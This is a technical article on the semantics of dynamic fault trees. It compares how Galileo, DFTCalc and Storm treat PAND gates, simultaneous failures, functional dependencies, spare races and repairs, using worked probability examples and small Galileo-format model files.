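Sullivan and Dugan describe the sequence enforcer as a constraint on the order of failures. If a short circuit cannot happen before the insulation fails, for instance, the program leaves histories that break this order out of the Markov chain. The output is a dummy, as with a dependency, and the user may connect it anywhere convenient. On FFORT's page, `seq` also enforces the order, but it is defined as a gate that fails when all its children have failed.

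A small electrical system shows the consequence. Fire breaks out if the insulation fails, a short circuit follows, and the breaker has failed too:

```
toplevel "Top";
"Top" or "Fire" "Order";
"Fire" and "Insulation" "Short" "Breaker";
"Order" seq "Insulation" "Short";
"Insulation" lambda=0.1;
"Short" lambda=0.5;
"Breaker" lambda=0.1;
```

Write a for the insulation's failure rate and b for the rate of the short circuit, which can occur only after the insulation has failed. The probability that both have happened by time t is

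$$1 - \frac{b\,e^{-at} - a\,e^{-bt}}{b-a}$$

which is 0.0206 at time 1. If "Order" is only a constraint, the top event also needs the breaker to fail, so its probability is 0.0206 × 0.0952 = 0.0020. If "Order" can itself fail, it triggers the top event without the breaker, and the answer is 0.0206. Deleting "Order" from the second line removes the ambiguity in any program that accepts several roots.

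With b = 0.5, the AND gate with a sequence enforcer has an unreliability of 0.0206, compared with 0.0374 for a plain AND gate and 0.0175 for a PAND gate with the same rates. With b = 20, its unreliability is 0.0906, 18 times the 0.0050 of the PAND gate.

A program without sequence enforcers can often produce the same result with a cold spare gate. If the short circuit is modeled as the insulation's cold spare, it cannot occur until the insulation has failed, and the resulting chain is identical. This works as long as no other gate claims the same component.

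### What each program accepts

Junges and colleagues compare the constructs covered by the semantics behind Galileo, DFTCalc and Storm. The table combines their comparison with the programs' documentation. A priority-OR gate fails if its leftmost input fails before the others. A probabilistic dependency passes on its trigger's failure only with a given probability. An Erlang distribution describes a component that fails after several stages of wear, each lasting an exponentially distributed time.

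| Construct | Galileo | DFTCalc | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAND gate | two inputs only | yes | inclusive version only |
| Priority-OR gate | no | no | inclusive version only |
| Sequence enforcer over gates | yes | no | yes |
| Whole subtree as a spare | no | yes | yes |
| One primary component in two spare gates | no | yes | no |
| Dependency triggered by a gate | no | yes | yes |
| Probabilistic dependency | no | no | yes |
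| Erlang distribution | no | yes | reads it, but no Markov analysis |
| Weibull distribution | yes | by approximation | reads it, but no Markov analysis |

The entry for dependencies in Galileo is doubtful. Junges and colleagues mark gates as unsupported triggers, but Sullivan and Dugan tell users to connect some triggers through an AND or OR gate, so the program must have accepted at least those two gate types as triggers. DFTRES can read whatever DFTCalc translates, and it can also read JANI, a format for networks of automata, without DFTCalc.

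When a program does not support something in the input file, the harmless outcome is for it to reject the file. Galileo checked each tree before the analysis and stopped with an error message if the tree was malformed. Storm can parse every element of the original format, but gives an error message if its analysis does not support an element or a parameter.

Silently changing a model's meaning is worse than rejecting the file, because the user still gets a result. Storm, for example, accepts both `csp` and `hsp` but gives them no separate meaning. A program could also skip an attribute such as `repl`. In the original format, `repl=3` stands for three identical copies of a component. Three copies with rate 0.1 under an AND gate all fail by time 1 with probability 0.00086, but a program that skipped the attribute would model a single component and return 0.0952. FFORT's list of attributes does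 not include `repl`. Running a file with one gate and one component with this attribute would show how a given program handles `repl`.

### Converting between formats

Even programs that are meant to share a format may need a converter. Basgöze, in *Reimplementing and Evaluating Static Fault Tree Analysis using BDDs*, found that SCRAM and XFTA both nominally support Open-PSA, an exchange format for static trees, but one uses the keyword `system-mission-time` and the other `mission-time`. Basgöze published a script that translates between the two programs' versions of Open-PSA and Storm's Galileo files.

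A similar confusion can arise between Storm's own two formats, which use `rate` for different parameters. In a Galileo file, `rate` is a parameter of the Weibull distribution and `lambda` is the exponential failure rate. In Storm's JSON format, `rate` is the exponential failure rate.

SAFT-GT, the toolchain from *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, attaches automatically generated attack trees to a drone's fault tree and uses Storm to calculate the mean time to failure from the resulting Galileo file. It leaves out spare gates and dependencies, whose meaning is disputed when a tree combines attacks and failures, but two of its other conversions still change the model.

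One toolchain replaces a PAND gate with an AND gate and a sequence enforcer, on the grounds that the combination simulates a PAND. For the rates 0.1 and 0.5, this raises the unreliability from 0.0175 to 0.0206. It has a larger effect on the toolchain's output, the mean time to failure, which is 12 for the replacement but not finite for the PAND gate. The replacement may well model an attack better, since an attacker must find a component before flooding it, but it is a different model, and Storm accepts PAND gates directly.

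The other conversion writes a probability as a failure rate. A damaged rotor has `probability=0.7` in the drone's fault tree and `lambda=0.7` in the printed Galileo file. Unlike a probability, a failure rate has a time unit, and the toolchain calculates attack rates per second. It derives them from EPSS scores, public estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit a known vulnerability, by assuming that the probability of the attack reaches the score after 30 days. Elsewhere the same paper describes the score as a probability over twelve months, which would make every attack rate about twelve times lower.

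Pekaric and colleagues, who built the toolchain, advise users to look only at changes in the mean time to failure, not its absolute value. This is a weak defence because the conversion does not affect all rates alike. With the printed rates, the rotor and a miscalculation with `lambda=0.2` bring the drone down after 1.11 seconds on average. Adding an attack with an EPSS score of 0.9 directly under the top gate would shorten this by about a millionth of a second, so even a serious new vulnerability would barely change the result. The paper also describes a decrease in the mean time to failure as an improvement in security, although it means that the drone fails sooner.

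To convert a probability p into a constant failure rate, an analyst has to know the period T it covers. The rate is then −ln(1 − p)/T. If the rotor's probability of 0.7 covered 30 days, its rate would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per second.

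## When two components fail at the same instant

Two programs can agree on every line of a file and still return different probabilities, because nothing in the format fixes the order in which a failure spreads through the gates. The order matters when one failure reaches a PAND gate by two routes. Katoen's example, for which DFTCalc returns 0.0175 and Storm 0.3935, has this shape:

```
toplevel "Z";
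"Z" pand "X" "B";
"X" or "A" "B";
"A" lambda=0.1 dorm=0.0;
"B" lambda=0.5 dorm=0.0;
```

Z is an inclusive PAND gate, and B feeds it both directly and through X.

### One failure, two routes

By time 1 the system has followed one of three histories:

| History | Probability | Z in DFTCalc | Z in Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| B still works | 0.6065 | has not failed | has not failed |
| A failed, then B | 0.0175 | failed | failed |
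| B failed while A still worked | 0.3760 | fail-safe | failed |

The programs differ only on the last row, in which B fails first. The probability of this is (5/6)(1 − e^(−0.6)) = 0.3760. In this history, B's failure has to reach both X and Z.

Suppose the program reaches X first. X fails, and when the program evaluates Z, both inputs have failed at the same instant. An inclusive gate fails in that case, so Z fails. Z then fails in every history in which B fails, and the unreliability is 0.0175 + 0.3760 = 0.3935, which is $1 - e^{-0.5}$.

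If the failure instead reaches Z first, Z's right input has failed while its left input still works. This is the wrong order, so Z becomes fail-safe. X fails at the same clock time, but too late to affect Z. Z can now fail only if A failed earlier, so the unreliability is that of PAND(A,B), 0.0175.

The result in Storm can also be derived without tracing any signals. X can never fail later than B, because B's failure causes X to fail. The condition "X no later than B" is therefore always true, and the whole tree is equivalent to B alone. In DFTCalc, X has to fail before B, which happens only if A fails before B. B is therefore a single point of failure in Storm but not in DFTCalc.

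### The gap for rare failures

The factor of 22 is small compared with what the same tree produces for reliable components. Write a and b for the failure rates and t for the mission time. If at and bt are both small, B fails with probability of about bt. Both components fail with probability of about at × bt, and A comes first in about half of those cases. The ratio of the two answers is then

$$\frac{bt}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(at)(bt)} = \frac{2}{at}$$

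The rate of B cancels out. For Katoen's numbers the formula gives 20, close to the exact ratio of 22.5. The next table gives exact values for two components with equal rates.

| Failure rate of A and of B | Mission time | A has to fail before B | B alone is enough | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 1,000 h | 4.53 × 10⁻³ | 9.52 × 10⁻² | 21 |
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 10 h | 5.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 × 10⁻³ | 2,001 |
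| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 10 h | 5.00 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | about 200,000 |

The gap is widest for reliable components and short missions. People most often need a calculated probability for these systems because they cannot wait to observe enough failures. If the target for the ten-hour mission in the middle row were 10⁻⁶, the system would meet it comfortably under DFTCalc's rules and miss it by a factor of a thousand under Storm's.

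Longer missions narrow the gap but don't close it. With Katoen's rates and no time limit, Storm's rules give a failure probability of 1 and a mean time to failure of 2, while DFTCalc's rules give a probability of 0.167 and an infinite mean time to failure.

### Inclusive and exclusive gates

Which answer is right depends on the system. For example, suppose a pumping station's main pump runs on a power bus, B. When the main pump stops, a changeover switch starts a diesel reserve pump. The switch fails if its electronics, A, fail or if bus B, which also powers it, fails. The station fails if the switch has failed by the time the main pump stops. A bus failure stops the pump and disables the switch at the same instant, so the reserve never starts. The tie should therefore count, and 0.3935 is the right answer for this station.

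Now let A be the fan that ventilates a battery room and B the power supply that drives the fan. If the fan fails first, gas collects, and a spark from the power supply's later failure ignites it. If the power supply fails while the fan still works, the fan stops at the same moment, and no gas has collected yet. The tie should not count, so 0.0175 is right. An analyst would write the same five-line file from either description.

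The distinction between inclusive and exclusive PAND gates separates these cases. An inclusive gate becomes fail-safe if an input fails while the one to its left still works. Otherwise, it fails once all its inputs have failed. An exclusive gate fails only if its inputs fail one at a time, from left to right. If one event disables A and B together and C fails an hour later, an inclusive gate over A, B and C fails, but an exclusive one does not. For Katoen's tree, an exclusive gate would give 0.0175 whichever way the failure of B propagated.

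Most descriptions of the priority-AND (PAND) gate don't say whether it fails when its inputs fail at the same instant. Walker and Papadopoulos, in *Qualitative Temporal Analysis*, observe that the original *Fault Tree Handbook*, which proposed the gate long before dynamic fault trees, never defined it accurately. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) defines the PAND gate only by its "predefined order" and lists a separate gate, Simultaneous-AND, for events that coincide. A reader could reasonably infer that its PAND gate excludes ties, but the paper's toolchain relies on Storm, which supports only the inclusive version.

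One reason for the vagueness is that ties seemed impossible. Rauzy (2015) notes in *Towards a Sound Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees* that most authors assume the inputs of a PAND gate are basic events, and he sees no good reason for the restriction. Independent components never fail at exactly the same instant, so a tie requires a shared component or a functional dependency. Junges and colleagues report that the structures that raise these questions occur in industrial case studies.

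### Why DFTCalc returns a single number

Junges and colleagues write that failures propagate in an arbitrary order in DFTCalc's semantics, which leaves the choice open. If so, DFTCalc should return a range for Katoen's tree, from 0.0175 if the failure of B always reaches Z first to 0.3935 if it always reaches X first. It returns a single value because of the way it connects its building blocks.

The small processes that DFTCalc builds for components and gates are *input/output interactive Markov chains*, a form that Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga define in *A Compositional Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees*. A process must send an output signal without delay, and it must be able to accept an input signal in every state. When processes share a signal, they all take the corresponding step together. Arnold and colleagues give the same rule for DFTCalc. If B fails while A works, the rule leads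 to the following steps:

1. B sends its failure signal. X and Z both have this signal as an input, so both receive it in the same step.
2. X is now ready to send its own failure signal. Z has received a signal from its right input and none from its left, so it is fail-safe.
3. X sends its signal. Z accepts it but can no longer fail.

None of these steps involves a choice, so the answer is a single value, 0.0175. The word "arbitrary" fits the general scheme but is too imprecise for a component connected directly to the PAND gate.

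A small change to the tree brings the choice back. Let Y be an OR gate with B as its only input, and let Z be PAND(X,Y). Y fails exactly when B fails, so an engineer would regard the tree as unchanged. But once B has sent its signal, X and Y are both ready to send their own, and the definitions allow either to go first. Z fails if X goes first and becomes fail-safe if Y does. By the published definitions, DFTCalc should therefore return the range from 0.0175 to 0.3935. Storm evaluates both X and Y before Z, so its answer should stay at 0.3935.

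The signals also make inclusive and exclusive gates harder to tell apart. Each step carries one signal, so gate Z always receives the failures of two different inputs one after the other, even when an engineer would call them simultaneous.

### Functional dependencies

A functional dependency can create the same problem without a shared component. In the next file, Z is an inclusive PAND gate directly over A and B, and the failure of B causes A to fail:

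```
toplevel "Z";
"Z" pand "A" "B";
"D" fdep "B" "A";
"A" lambda=0.1 dorm=0.0;
"B" lambda=0.5 dorm=0.0;
```

The critical history is again B failing while A works. Junges and colleagues find that Galileo's semantics applies dependencies before evaluating any gate, while Storm's applies them afterwards.

Under Galileo's rule, A has already failed when Z is evaluated. Both inputs have failed at the same instant, which satisfies the inclusive gate, so Z fails whenever B does and the answer should be 0.3935. Under Storm's rule, Z is evaluated while A still works, so Z becomes fail-safe before the dependency makes A fail, and the answer should be 0.0175. Both numbers are derived from the published rules, not from reported runs. DFTCalc should also return 0.0175, because B's signal reaches Z directly and any signal about A arrives at least one step later.

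Galileo and Storm should therefore give the same result for Katoen's tree and different results for this one. An analyst who tested only shared components would miss the difference.

One rule can also give zero where the other gives a sizeable probability. This happens when the dependency is reversed, so that A triggers B, and the gate is exclusive. If dependencies come first, B fails either before A or at the same instant, and neither case satisfies an exclusive gate, so the top event is impossible. If gates come first, the gate registers A's failure while B still works, and the dependency then makes B fail. Z therefore fails whenever A fails first, which has probability (1/6)(1 − e^(−0.6)) = 0.0752. With an inclusive gate, both rules give 0.0752.

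#### Replacing a dependency by an OR gate

For models without repairs, Ruijters and Stoelinga advised replacing a dependency with an OR gate. Rauzy uses the same rewriting and credits it to the NASA handbook. Here, A is replaced under Z by OR(A,B), which combines A with its trigger B. This gives PAND(OR(A,B),B), which is Katoen's tree.

| Program | With the dependency | With the OR gate |
|---|---|---|
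| Galileo | 0.3935 (derived) | 0.3935 (derived) |
| DFTCalc | 0.0175 (derived) | 0.0175 (reported) |
| Storm | 0.0175 (derived) | 0.3935 (reported) |

The rewriting preserves the answer under the rules of Galileo and DFTCalc but multiplies Storm's answer by 22. The rewriting is safe in Storm if the only gates above the component are order-independent ones, such as AND, OR and voting gates, as in most of the standard benchmarks. Machine-checked proofs do not yet protect against such a change in the answer. Katoen reports that a theorem prover has confirmed 22 of the 29 rules in one catalogue of simplifications for dynamic fault trees, but that work did not formalise spare gates or functional dependencies.

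#### A common trigger

Ties can also arise when a third component disables both inputs. Suppose the failure of T, which has a rate of 0.1, causes both A and B to fail, and Z is PAND(A,B) with the usual rates. If A has already failed when T fails, B fails after A, as the gate requires. If both are still working, they fail at the same instant. The probability of such a tie within the mission is (0.1/0.7)(1 − e^(−0.7)) = 0.0719. All other ways for Z to fail have a combined probability of 0.0197.

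The unreliability is 0.0916 if the tie counts and 0.0197 if it does not. Galileo's rules should give 0.0916, because both components have failed before the program evaluates the gate. Under Storm's rules, the dependency makes A and B fail one at a time, with a gate evaluation in between, but the order is unspecified, so the answer should be the range from 0.0197 to 0.0916. A program that gave each order the same probability would return the midpoint, 0.0556, which would be wrong both for a system in which ties always count and for one in which they never do.

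### Five sets of rules in one Petri net

Junges and colleagues expressed the programs' different rules in a common form by translating dynamic fault trees into *Petri nets*. A Petri net has places that hold tokens and transitions that move or create them. Timed transitions fire after a random time and represent component failures, while immediate transitions fire at once and represent the responses of gates. Some arcs block a transition as long as a particular place holds a token.

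In the net for Katoen's tree, the failure of B puts a token in the place "B failed". If A still works, two immediate transitions can then fire. One puts a token in "X failed". The other puts a token in "Z fail-safe", but only if "X failed" has no token. If "X failed" receives its token first, the second transition is blocked, and a third transition, which requires both inputs to have failed, puts a token in "Z failed". If "Z fail-safe" receives its token first, the third transition is permanently blocked.

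Every transition has a priority, and among the transitions that could fire, one with the highest priority fires first. Storm's result requires giving the transition that makes X fail a higher priority than Z's transitions. If two transitions have the same priority, they are in conflict, and the net can either give every candidate the same probability or leave the choice open and produce a range of results. The places, transitions and arcs stay the same under all these rules.

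Junges and colleagues reproduce five published or proposed semantics in this way. The table shows how they classify each one, and its last two columns give the resulting answers for PAND(OR(A,B),B) and for PAND(A,B) with B triggering A.

| Semantics | Order through gates | Dependencies | Conflicts | Shared B | B triggers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain (Galileo) | inputs before gates | before gates | equal probabilities | 0.3935 | 0.3935 |
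| Interactive Markov chains (DFTCalc) | any order | interleaved with gates | left open | 0.0175 to 0.3935 | 0.0175 to 0.3935 |
| Markov automaton (Storm) | inputs before gates | after gates | left open | 0.3935 | 0.0175 |
| Earlier Petri net, from 2005 | any order | interleaved with gates | equal probabilities | 0.2055 | 0.2055 |
| New Petri net, from 2018 | inputs before gates | before gates | left open | 0.3935 | 0.3935 |

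The value 0.2055 is 0.0175 plus half of 0.3760, because the earlier Petri net in effect gives two outcomes equal probability when B fails first. Neither DFTCalc nor Storm produces this value, although the tree is the same and no program has made a numerical error.

DFTCalc's row in the classification allows more behaviour than DFTCalc exhibits. In the net, B's failure reaches X and Z through separate transitions, which can fire in either order. In DFTCalc's own definitions, one shared signal reaches both in a single step. The net therefore allows a history that DFTCalc excludes, and DFTCalc's result of 0.0175 is the lower end of the net's range. Any value in that range would be consistent with the classification, but only the shared-signal rule predicts which one DFTCalc prints.

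How the rules handle conflicts matters elsewhere too. For example, when two spare gates need the same spare at the same instant, the rules must either specify which gate gets it or leave the choice open.

Junges and colleagues built the translation into Storm and converted each of their test trees to a net in less than a second. A level-crossing tree with 103 nodes became a net with 376 places. The size of the net is proportional to the size of the tree, apart from a factor that depends on the largest number of inputs to one gate.

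#### Dependencies triggered by gates

The rule "dependencies before gates" is simple as long as every trigger is a component. If a trigger is itself a gate, the program has to evaluate at least that gate first. Suppose the failure of B makes gate S fail, S triggers a dependency that makes C fail, and a PAND gate compares B with C. For the failures of B and C to count as simultaneous, the program has to evaluate S and apply the dependency before it evaluates the PAND gate.

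The new Petri net does this with more flexible priorities. A PAND or spare gate always comes after its inputs. AND and OR gates may share a priority with their inputs, because the order in which their inputs fail does not affect them. A dependency's priority may not be higher than its trigger's or lower than that of the components it makes fail.

Some trees allow no such arrangement. In one example, an exclusive priority-OR gate fails if A fails strictly before B, and its failure triggers B. When A fails first, the gate fails, so B fails at the same instant. But then A did not fail strictly before B, and the gate should not have failed. The same contradiction appears in the priorities, because B would need a higher priority than itself. Junges and colleagues propose rejecting such trees as ill-formed. Rules that work through the tree one step at a time would accept the model and, at the usual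 rates, return 0.0752, the probability that A fails first.

Predictions about Galileo are also less certain when a gate triggers the dependency. Junges and colleagues note that Galileo's published algorithm, which is supposed to follow the Markov chain semantics, gives different results for such trees. The trigger in the five-line file above is a component, so this discrepancy does not affect the predicted 0.3935, but nobody can run Galileo to confirm that value.

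### Which rules are preferable

The group behind Galileo formalised its rules early. Coppit, Sullivan and Dugan distinguished inclusive from exclusive PAND gates in a 2000 conference paper, which they followed up with *A Formal Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2002). According to Boudali and colleagues, writing the rules in a formal specification language exposed several ambiguities, including trees that left a choice open. Every tree had to become an ordinary Markov chain, so the formalisation replaced each open choice with a fixed rule or with probabilities.

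This is practical because the user always gets one number, but it hides that the number depends on a decision the analyst never made. In a fault tree for a real plant, a 50:50 chance that one signal arrives before another is an assumption about the plant, and someone should have evidence for it.

Boudali and colleagues leave the choice open, and they object that the older semantics is hard to understand because it does not build the meaning of a tree from the meanings of its gates. Their own approach does, but the example with the one-input gate Y shows that a gate with no effect on the system can change the answer from a single number to a wide range. Analysts routinely add such gates to give a component a readable label or to leave room for a later extension.

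In Rauzy's translation, a change in a component updates all gates above it in a single step that takes no time, so inputs that share a cause change together. His PAND gate does not fail on a tie, which gives 0.0175 for Katoen's tree. He considers the opposite choice, or even leaving the outcome undetermined, equally acceptable, and suggests a library with several kinds of PAND gate so that the analyst can pick the one that suits the system.

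He is stricter about a common trigger for both inputs of a PAND gate. The outcome depends on which input the trigger reaches first, and he thinks such a model "should probably be considered as incorrect", although his tools could accept both orders and weight them. This seems too strict, because his own rewriting replaces the dependency with OR gates. Both inputs then change at the same instant, so no order remains to be chosen, and his standard gate gives 0.0197. Plants have power supplies whose failure disables two components together, and analysts need a way to describe them.

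The argument for evaluating inputs before gates is that whether two inputs fail together then depends on their causes, not on how many gates lie in between. Junges and colleagues describe their new semantics, which also applies dependencies before the gates they affect, as probably more intuitive than the older ones. Under it, Katoen's tree, the version with the extra gate Y and the version with a dependency all give 0.3935, as three descriptions of the same behaviour should. The main drawbacks are that it excludes the paradoxical trees and that it still needs Rauzy's choice of gates, because evaluation order does not distinguish the pumping station from the battery room. With both an inclusive and an exclusive gate, the analyst can choose whether to obtain 0.3935 or 0.0175.

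Storm has only part of this combination. It evaluates inputs before gates, but it applies dependencies last and has no exclusive PAND gate. *Fault Trees and Reliability Engineering*, a page on Sebastian Junges's website, traces such difficulties to the fact that people developed the gates independently, each with its own local meaning. The side effects appeared only when analysts combined the gates. Junges and three colleagues examined these side effects in *Uncovering Dynamic Fault Trees* (2016), which RWTH Aachen announced as a comparison of the existing interpretations.

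For a tree as small as Katoen's, the analyst can avoid the question. If a tie should not count, PAND(A,B) gives 0.0175 in every program. If it should, component B alone gives 0.3935. In a larger tree, it helps to write down what should happen at each PAND gate with a shared cause when that cause occurs, and then check that the chosen program does it.

### Whether current versions still follow these rules

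The classification dates from 2018, and both Storm and DFTCalc have changed since. The best later evidence is Katoen's 2023 talk. Its results for the shared component match the classification for Storm and the signal rule for DFTCalc, and Katoen explains them with the same priorities as the 2018 paper. He does not test the order of dependencies. Neither source gives a result for a tree like PAND(A,B) with B triggering A, so the 0.0175 predicted for Storm is inferred from the description of its semantics.

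Matthias Volk, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, returned to the subject in his doctoral thesis, *Dynamic fault trees* (2023). The accompanying *Artefact for PhD thesis "Dynamic Fault Trees"* (2023) contains example files, logs and the programs, so anyone can run small trees on the versions he used and compare the results with those from a current installation.

The two five-line files are enough for a first check. A program that returns 0.3935 for the file with the OR gate and 0.0175 for the file with the dependency behaves as the classification describes for Storm. A program that returns 0.3935 for both applies dependencies before gates, as Galileo's rules require. DFTCalc should return 0.0175 for both.

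## Spare components and repairs

Simultaneous failures also cause trouble below spare gates, where two gates may need the last spare at the same moment. Junges and colleagues illustrate this *spare race* with a tree in which one failure, X, disables two components that share a replacement:

```
toplevel "Z";
"Z" pand "S1" "S2";
"S1" csp "A" "C";
"S2" csp "B" "C";
"D" fdep "X" "A" "B";
"X" lambda=0.5 dorm=1.0;
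"A" lambda=0.0 dorm=1.0;
"B" lambda=0.0 dorm=1.0;
"C" lambda=0.5 dorm=0.0;
```

With these rates, A and B never fail on their own, and C cannot fail until a gate uses it. If a program rejects a rate of zero, a tiny rate such as 10⁻¹² works instead. When X fails, S1 and S2 both need C.

- If S1 gets C, S2 fails at once while S1 still works. That is the wrong order for Z, which becomes fail-safe, so the probability of failure is 0.
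- If S2 gets C, S1 fails at once, and Z fails when C does. X and C then have to fail one after the other within the mission, which has probability $1 - 1.5\,e^{-0.5}$ = 0.0902.

Galileo's semantics gives the two outcomes equal probability, so the answer is 0.0451. DFTCalc and Storm leave the choice between them open, so their answer is a range from 0 to 0.0902. In Storm, the choice is whether the dependency disables A or B first. If it disables A first, S1 has already claimed C by the time B fails. In DFTCalc, the choice is the order of the signals.

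A program that works with open choices calculates the lowest or the highest probability over all ways of settling them, and each needs its own calculation. For the pump system mentioned earlier, Katoen and Stoelinga give both ends of CORAL's range. If a program prints only one value, readers can't tell from the number which end it is. Running the file above shows what a given installation calculates. A result of 0 is the minimum, 0.0902 is the maximum, and 0.0451 means that the program gives each option equal probability.

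An analyst who knows that S1 always gets the spare can express this in Storm by chaining the dependencies, so that X triggers A and A triggers B. S1 then claims C before B fails, and the answer should be 0. Reversing the chain, so that X triggers B and B triggers A, should give 0.0902. Chaining has this effect only under Storm's rules. Galileo's semantics applies every dependency before evaluating any gate, so A and B still fail together and the answer stays at 0.0451. DFTCalc should still return the whole range, because B's failure signal can arrive before S1's claim. The chain is also safe only because A never fails alone in this model. Otherwise each failure of A would make B fail too.

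### A coin toss or a range

The coin toss gives an engineer one number to compare with a safety target. The need to settle the choice is stronger in simulation, because every run must have an outcome. Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of non-Markovian repairable fault trees through rare event simulation*, point out that simulation cannot handle an open choice, and they restrict the input instead. In their trees, a component under a spare gate may not also depend on a trigger. The file above breaks this rule because A and B are each under a spare gate and also depend on a trigger.

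When a model has more than one race, tossing a coin at each race is different from being uncertain about which order the controller uses. Suppose a plant has ten copies of the tree above and fails if any of them does. All ten have the same type of controller, but it is not known whether that type serves S1 or S2 first. The plant never fails if S1 is served first, and fails with probability $1 - (1 - 0.0902)^{10}$ = 0.611 if S2 is. An analyst who considers the two orders equally likely should report 0.306. A program that tosses a coin at every race returns 0.370, because it chooses the order independently for each controller.

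The gates do not always have an equal chance of claiming a shared spare. In the Petri net that Junges and colleagues use to represent Galileo's semantics, every possible next step is equally likely, and a gate takes one step for each component it has to consider. Suppose S2 lists another spare before C, and that spare has already failed. S1 then needs two steps to claim C and S2 needs three, so S1 wins with probability 11/16 instead of 1/2.

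The range from 0 to 0.611 includes both 0.306 and 0.370 and is valid whatever the controllers do, but it is too wide to show whether the system meets a target of 0.1. In a larger tree, the upper end may also combine outcomes that no real controller would produce, such as serving the left gate in one race and the right gate in the next, depending on which is worse at the time. A wide range is therefore best treated as a reason to find out how the equipment behaves. If maintenance logs showed that S2 won one race in ten, the answer for the single tree would be 0.0090. Both the Petri nets of Junges and colleagues and the translation by Rauzy accept such probabilities as weights.

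### Races that change nothing

Most open choices don't affect the result, and researchers call such non-determinism *spurious*. If Z were an AND gate, the loser of the race would fail with X and the winner would fail with C, so the probability would be 0.0902 whichever won. With an OR gate, it would be 0.3935, the probability that X fails.

Storm removes much of the choice over the order of dependencies before the calculation. Volk, Junges and Katoen (2016), in *Advancing Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*, identify groups of dependencies whose order cannot affect the result and explore only one order for each group. They report that this leaves no choice in the vast majority of trees in the literature, so Storm users may rarely see a range of results instead of a single value.

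The absence of PAND gates is not enough to make a race harmless. Take the tree with the AND gate and give S1 a second cold spare, E, also with a failure rate of 0.5:

- If S1 gets C, S2 fails for good, and S1 runs on C and then on E. X, C and E have to fail in turn, with probability 0.0144.
- If S2 gets C, S1 takes E, and the two spares run side by side. The probability that X and then both spares fail is 0.0256.

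Even with no gates left that compare the order of failures, the choice of winner still changes the result by a factor of 1.8 because it determines how soon the second spare starts to wear.

Monti, Budde and D'Argenio (2020), in *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions*, instead tried to guarantee that every remaining choice is spurious. They require *confluence*, which means that when two instantaneous steps are possible, taking them in either order leads to the same state. An ordinary PAND gate violates this when its inputs fail together. Their PAND gate therefore becomes fail-safe only if the left input keeps working for some time after the right input fails. If both inputs fail at the same instant, the gate fails, whatever order the signals arrive in. For Katoen's tree with the shared component, this rule gives 0.3935.

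Monti and colleagues proved the guarantee for trees without spare gates. They found no general proof for spare gates and instead used scripts to check a number of configurations.

### Spares inside spares

A spare may itself contain a spare gate. Junges and colleagues describe a communication system with a main radio and a backup. Each radio has an antenna and a power adaptor, and the radios share one spare battery. Suppose the backup's adaptor fails while the backup is not in use. Under *early claiming*, the backup takes the battery immediately, and the main radio can no longer use it. Under *late claiming*, the battery stays available until the backup goes into service. Storm uses early claiming and DFTCalc uses late claiming, while Galileo's semantics does not cover nested spares.

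To see the effect on a probability, let the battery and the main radio's antenna be perfectly reliable. Both adaptors fail at rate 0.5 from the start, and the backup's antenna fails at rate 0.5 once the backup is in use. Under late claiming, the main radio always gets the battery when its adaptor fails, so the system never fails. Under early claiming, it fails if the backup's adaptor goes first, then the main adaptor, and then the backup's antenna. By time 1 this has a probability of

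$$\int_0^1 0.5\,e^{-0.5s}\,(1-e^{-0.5s})\,(1-e^{-0.5(1-s)})\,ds = 0.0128$$

where s is the time at which the main adaptor fails. DFTCalc should therefore return 0 and Storm 0.0128. If the main radio's antenna were the weak part, early claiming would do better, because it can leave the battery with the radio that has a working antenna. The right rule depends on whether the real backup connects itself to the battery while it is switched off.

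Late claiming also raises the question of when a dormant backup's power unit fails. Suppose the backup's adaptor and the battery have both failed, but the backup has not yet tried to use either. Under *early failing*, the power unit fails immediately, while under *late failing* it fails only when the backup goes into service. This difference can change the outcome of a PAND gate above the power unit. Junges and colleagues conclude that the existing semantics poorly support late claiming of nested spares.

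#### Activation

Claiming and activation are separate events. A spare claimed by a dormant gate stays dormant, so a cold battery reserved for the backup still cannot fail. When an active gate claims a subtree, all the components in it switch to their full failure rates, except that under a nested spare gate only the component in use becomes active.

Suppose a main pump has a backup unit consisting of a second pump and a third in reserve, and each pump has a failure rate of 0.5 in use and 0 in storage. If the third pump stays cold until the second fails, the unreliability at time 1 is 0.0144. If a program instead activates both backup pumps when the main pump fails, the unreliability is 0.0256. The race with the second spare gives the same two values because there, too, the last component either stays cold until it is needed or is activated early and can fail sooner.

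#### Identical components

Large trees often contain several copies of the same part, and a program can avoid many states by recording how many copies have failed instead of which ones. When either of two identical parts fails, Storm can treat it as the first. Volk and colleagues allow this only if the parts connect to the rest of the tree through the same node and the quantity being calculated does not depend on which one failed.

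A PAND gate over two identical components with rate 0.5 shows why the conditions are necessary. The gate fails by time 1 with probability 0.0774, half the AND gate's 0.1548, because both orders of failure are equally likely. A program that only counted failures could not distinguish the orders and would return 0.1548. Merging can also give wrong results for individual components. If either of two copies can bring down the system, each causes half of the system failures, but the merged chain would attribute all of them to the first copy.

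A similar problem arises when the input file gives only the number of copies of a component. For example, three copies with failure rate 0.1 under an AND gate can be written as one line with `repl=3`, alongside a dependency whose trigger fails at rate 0.5. Because the copies share a name, the file doesn't specify whether the trigger disables all of them or only one. The unreliability is 0.3940 if it disables all three and 0.0041 if it disables one. Writing out each copy separately removes the ambiguity.

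### What a repair undoes

Most definitions of dynamic gates assume that components stay broken. Once repairs are possible, each gate needs further rules:

| Question | FFORT's format | Monti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries out repairs? | each component has its own repair rate, or waits for an inspection | a repair box, which handles one component at a time |
| Does a PAND gate still count its left input's failure after a repair? | no rule | no, if the repair comes before the right input fails |
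| Does a spare gate return to its first component? | no rule | yes, and it releases the spare |
| Do dependent components work again when the trigger does? | they have failed and need their own repair | yes, unless they have failed themselves |

DFTRES gets its gates from DFTCalc when it reads a Galileo file, so the two should follow the same rules. Budde and colleagues do not state in their description of DFTRES how a PAND or spare gate responds to a repair. Anyone reproducing their results for the repairable versions of HECS and FTPP, which both have spare gates, would first have to find out how DFTCalc handles repairs.

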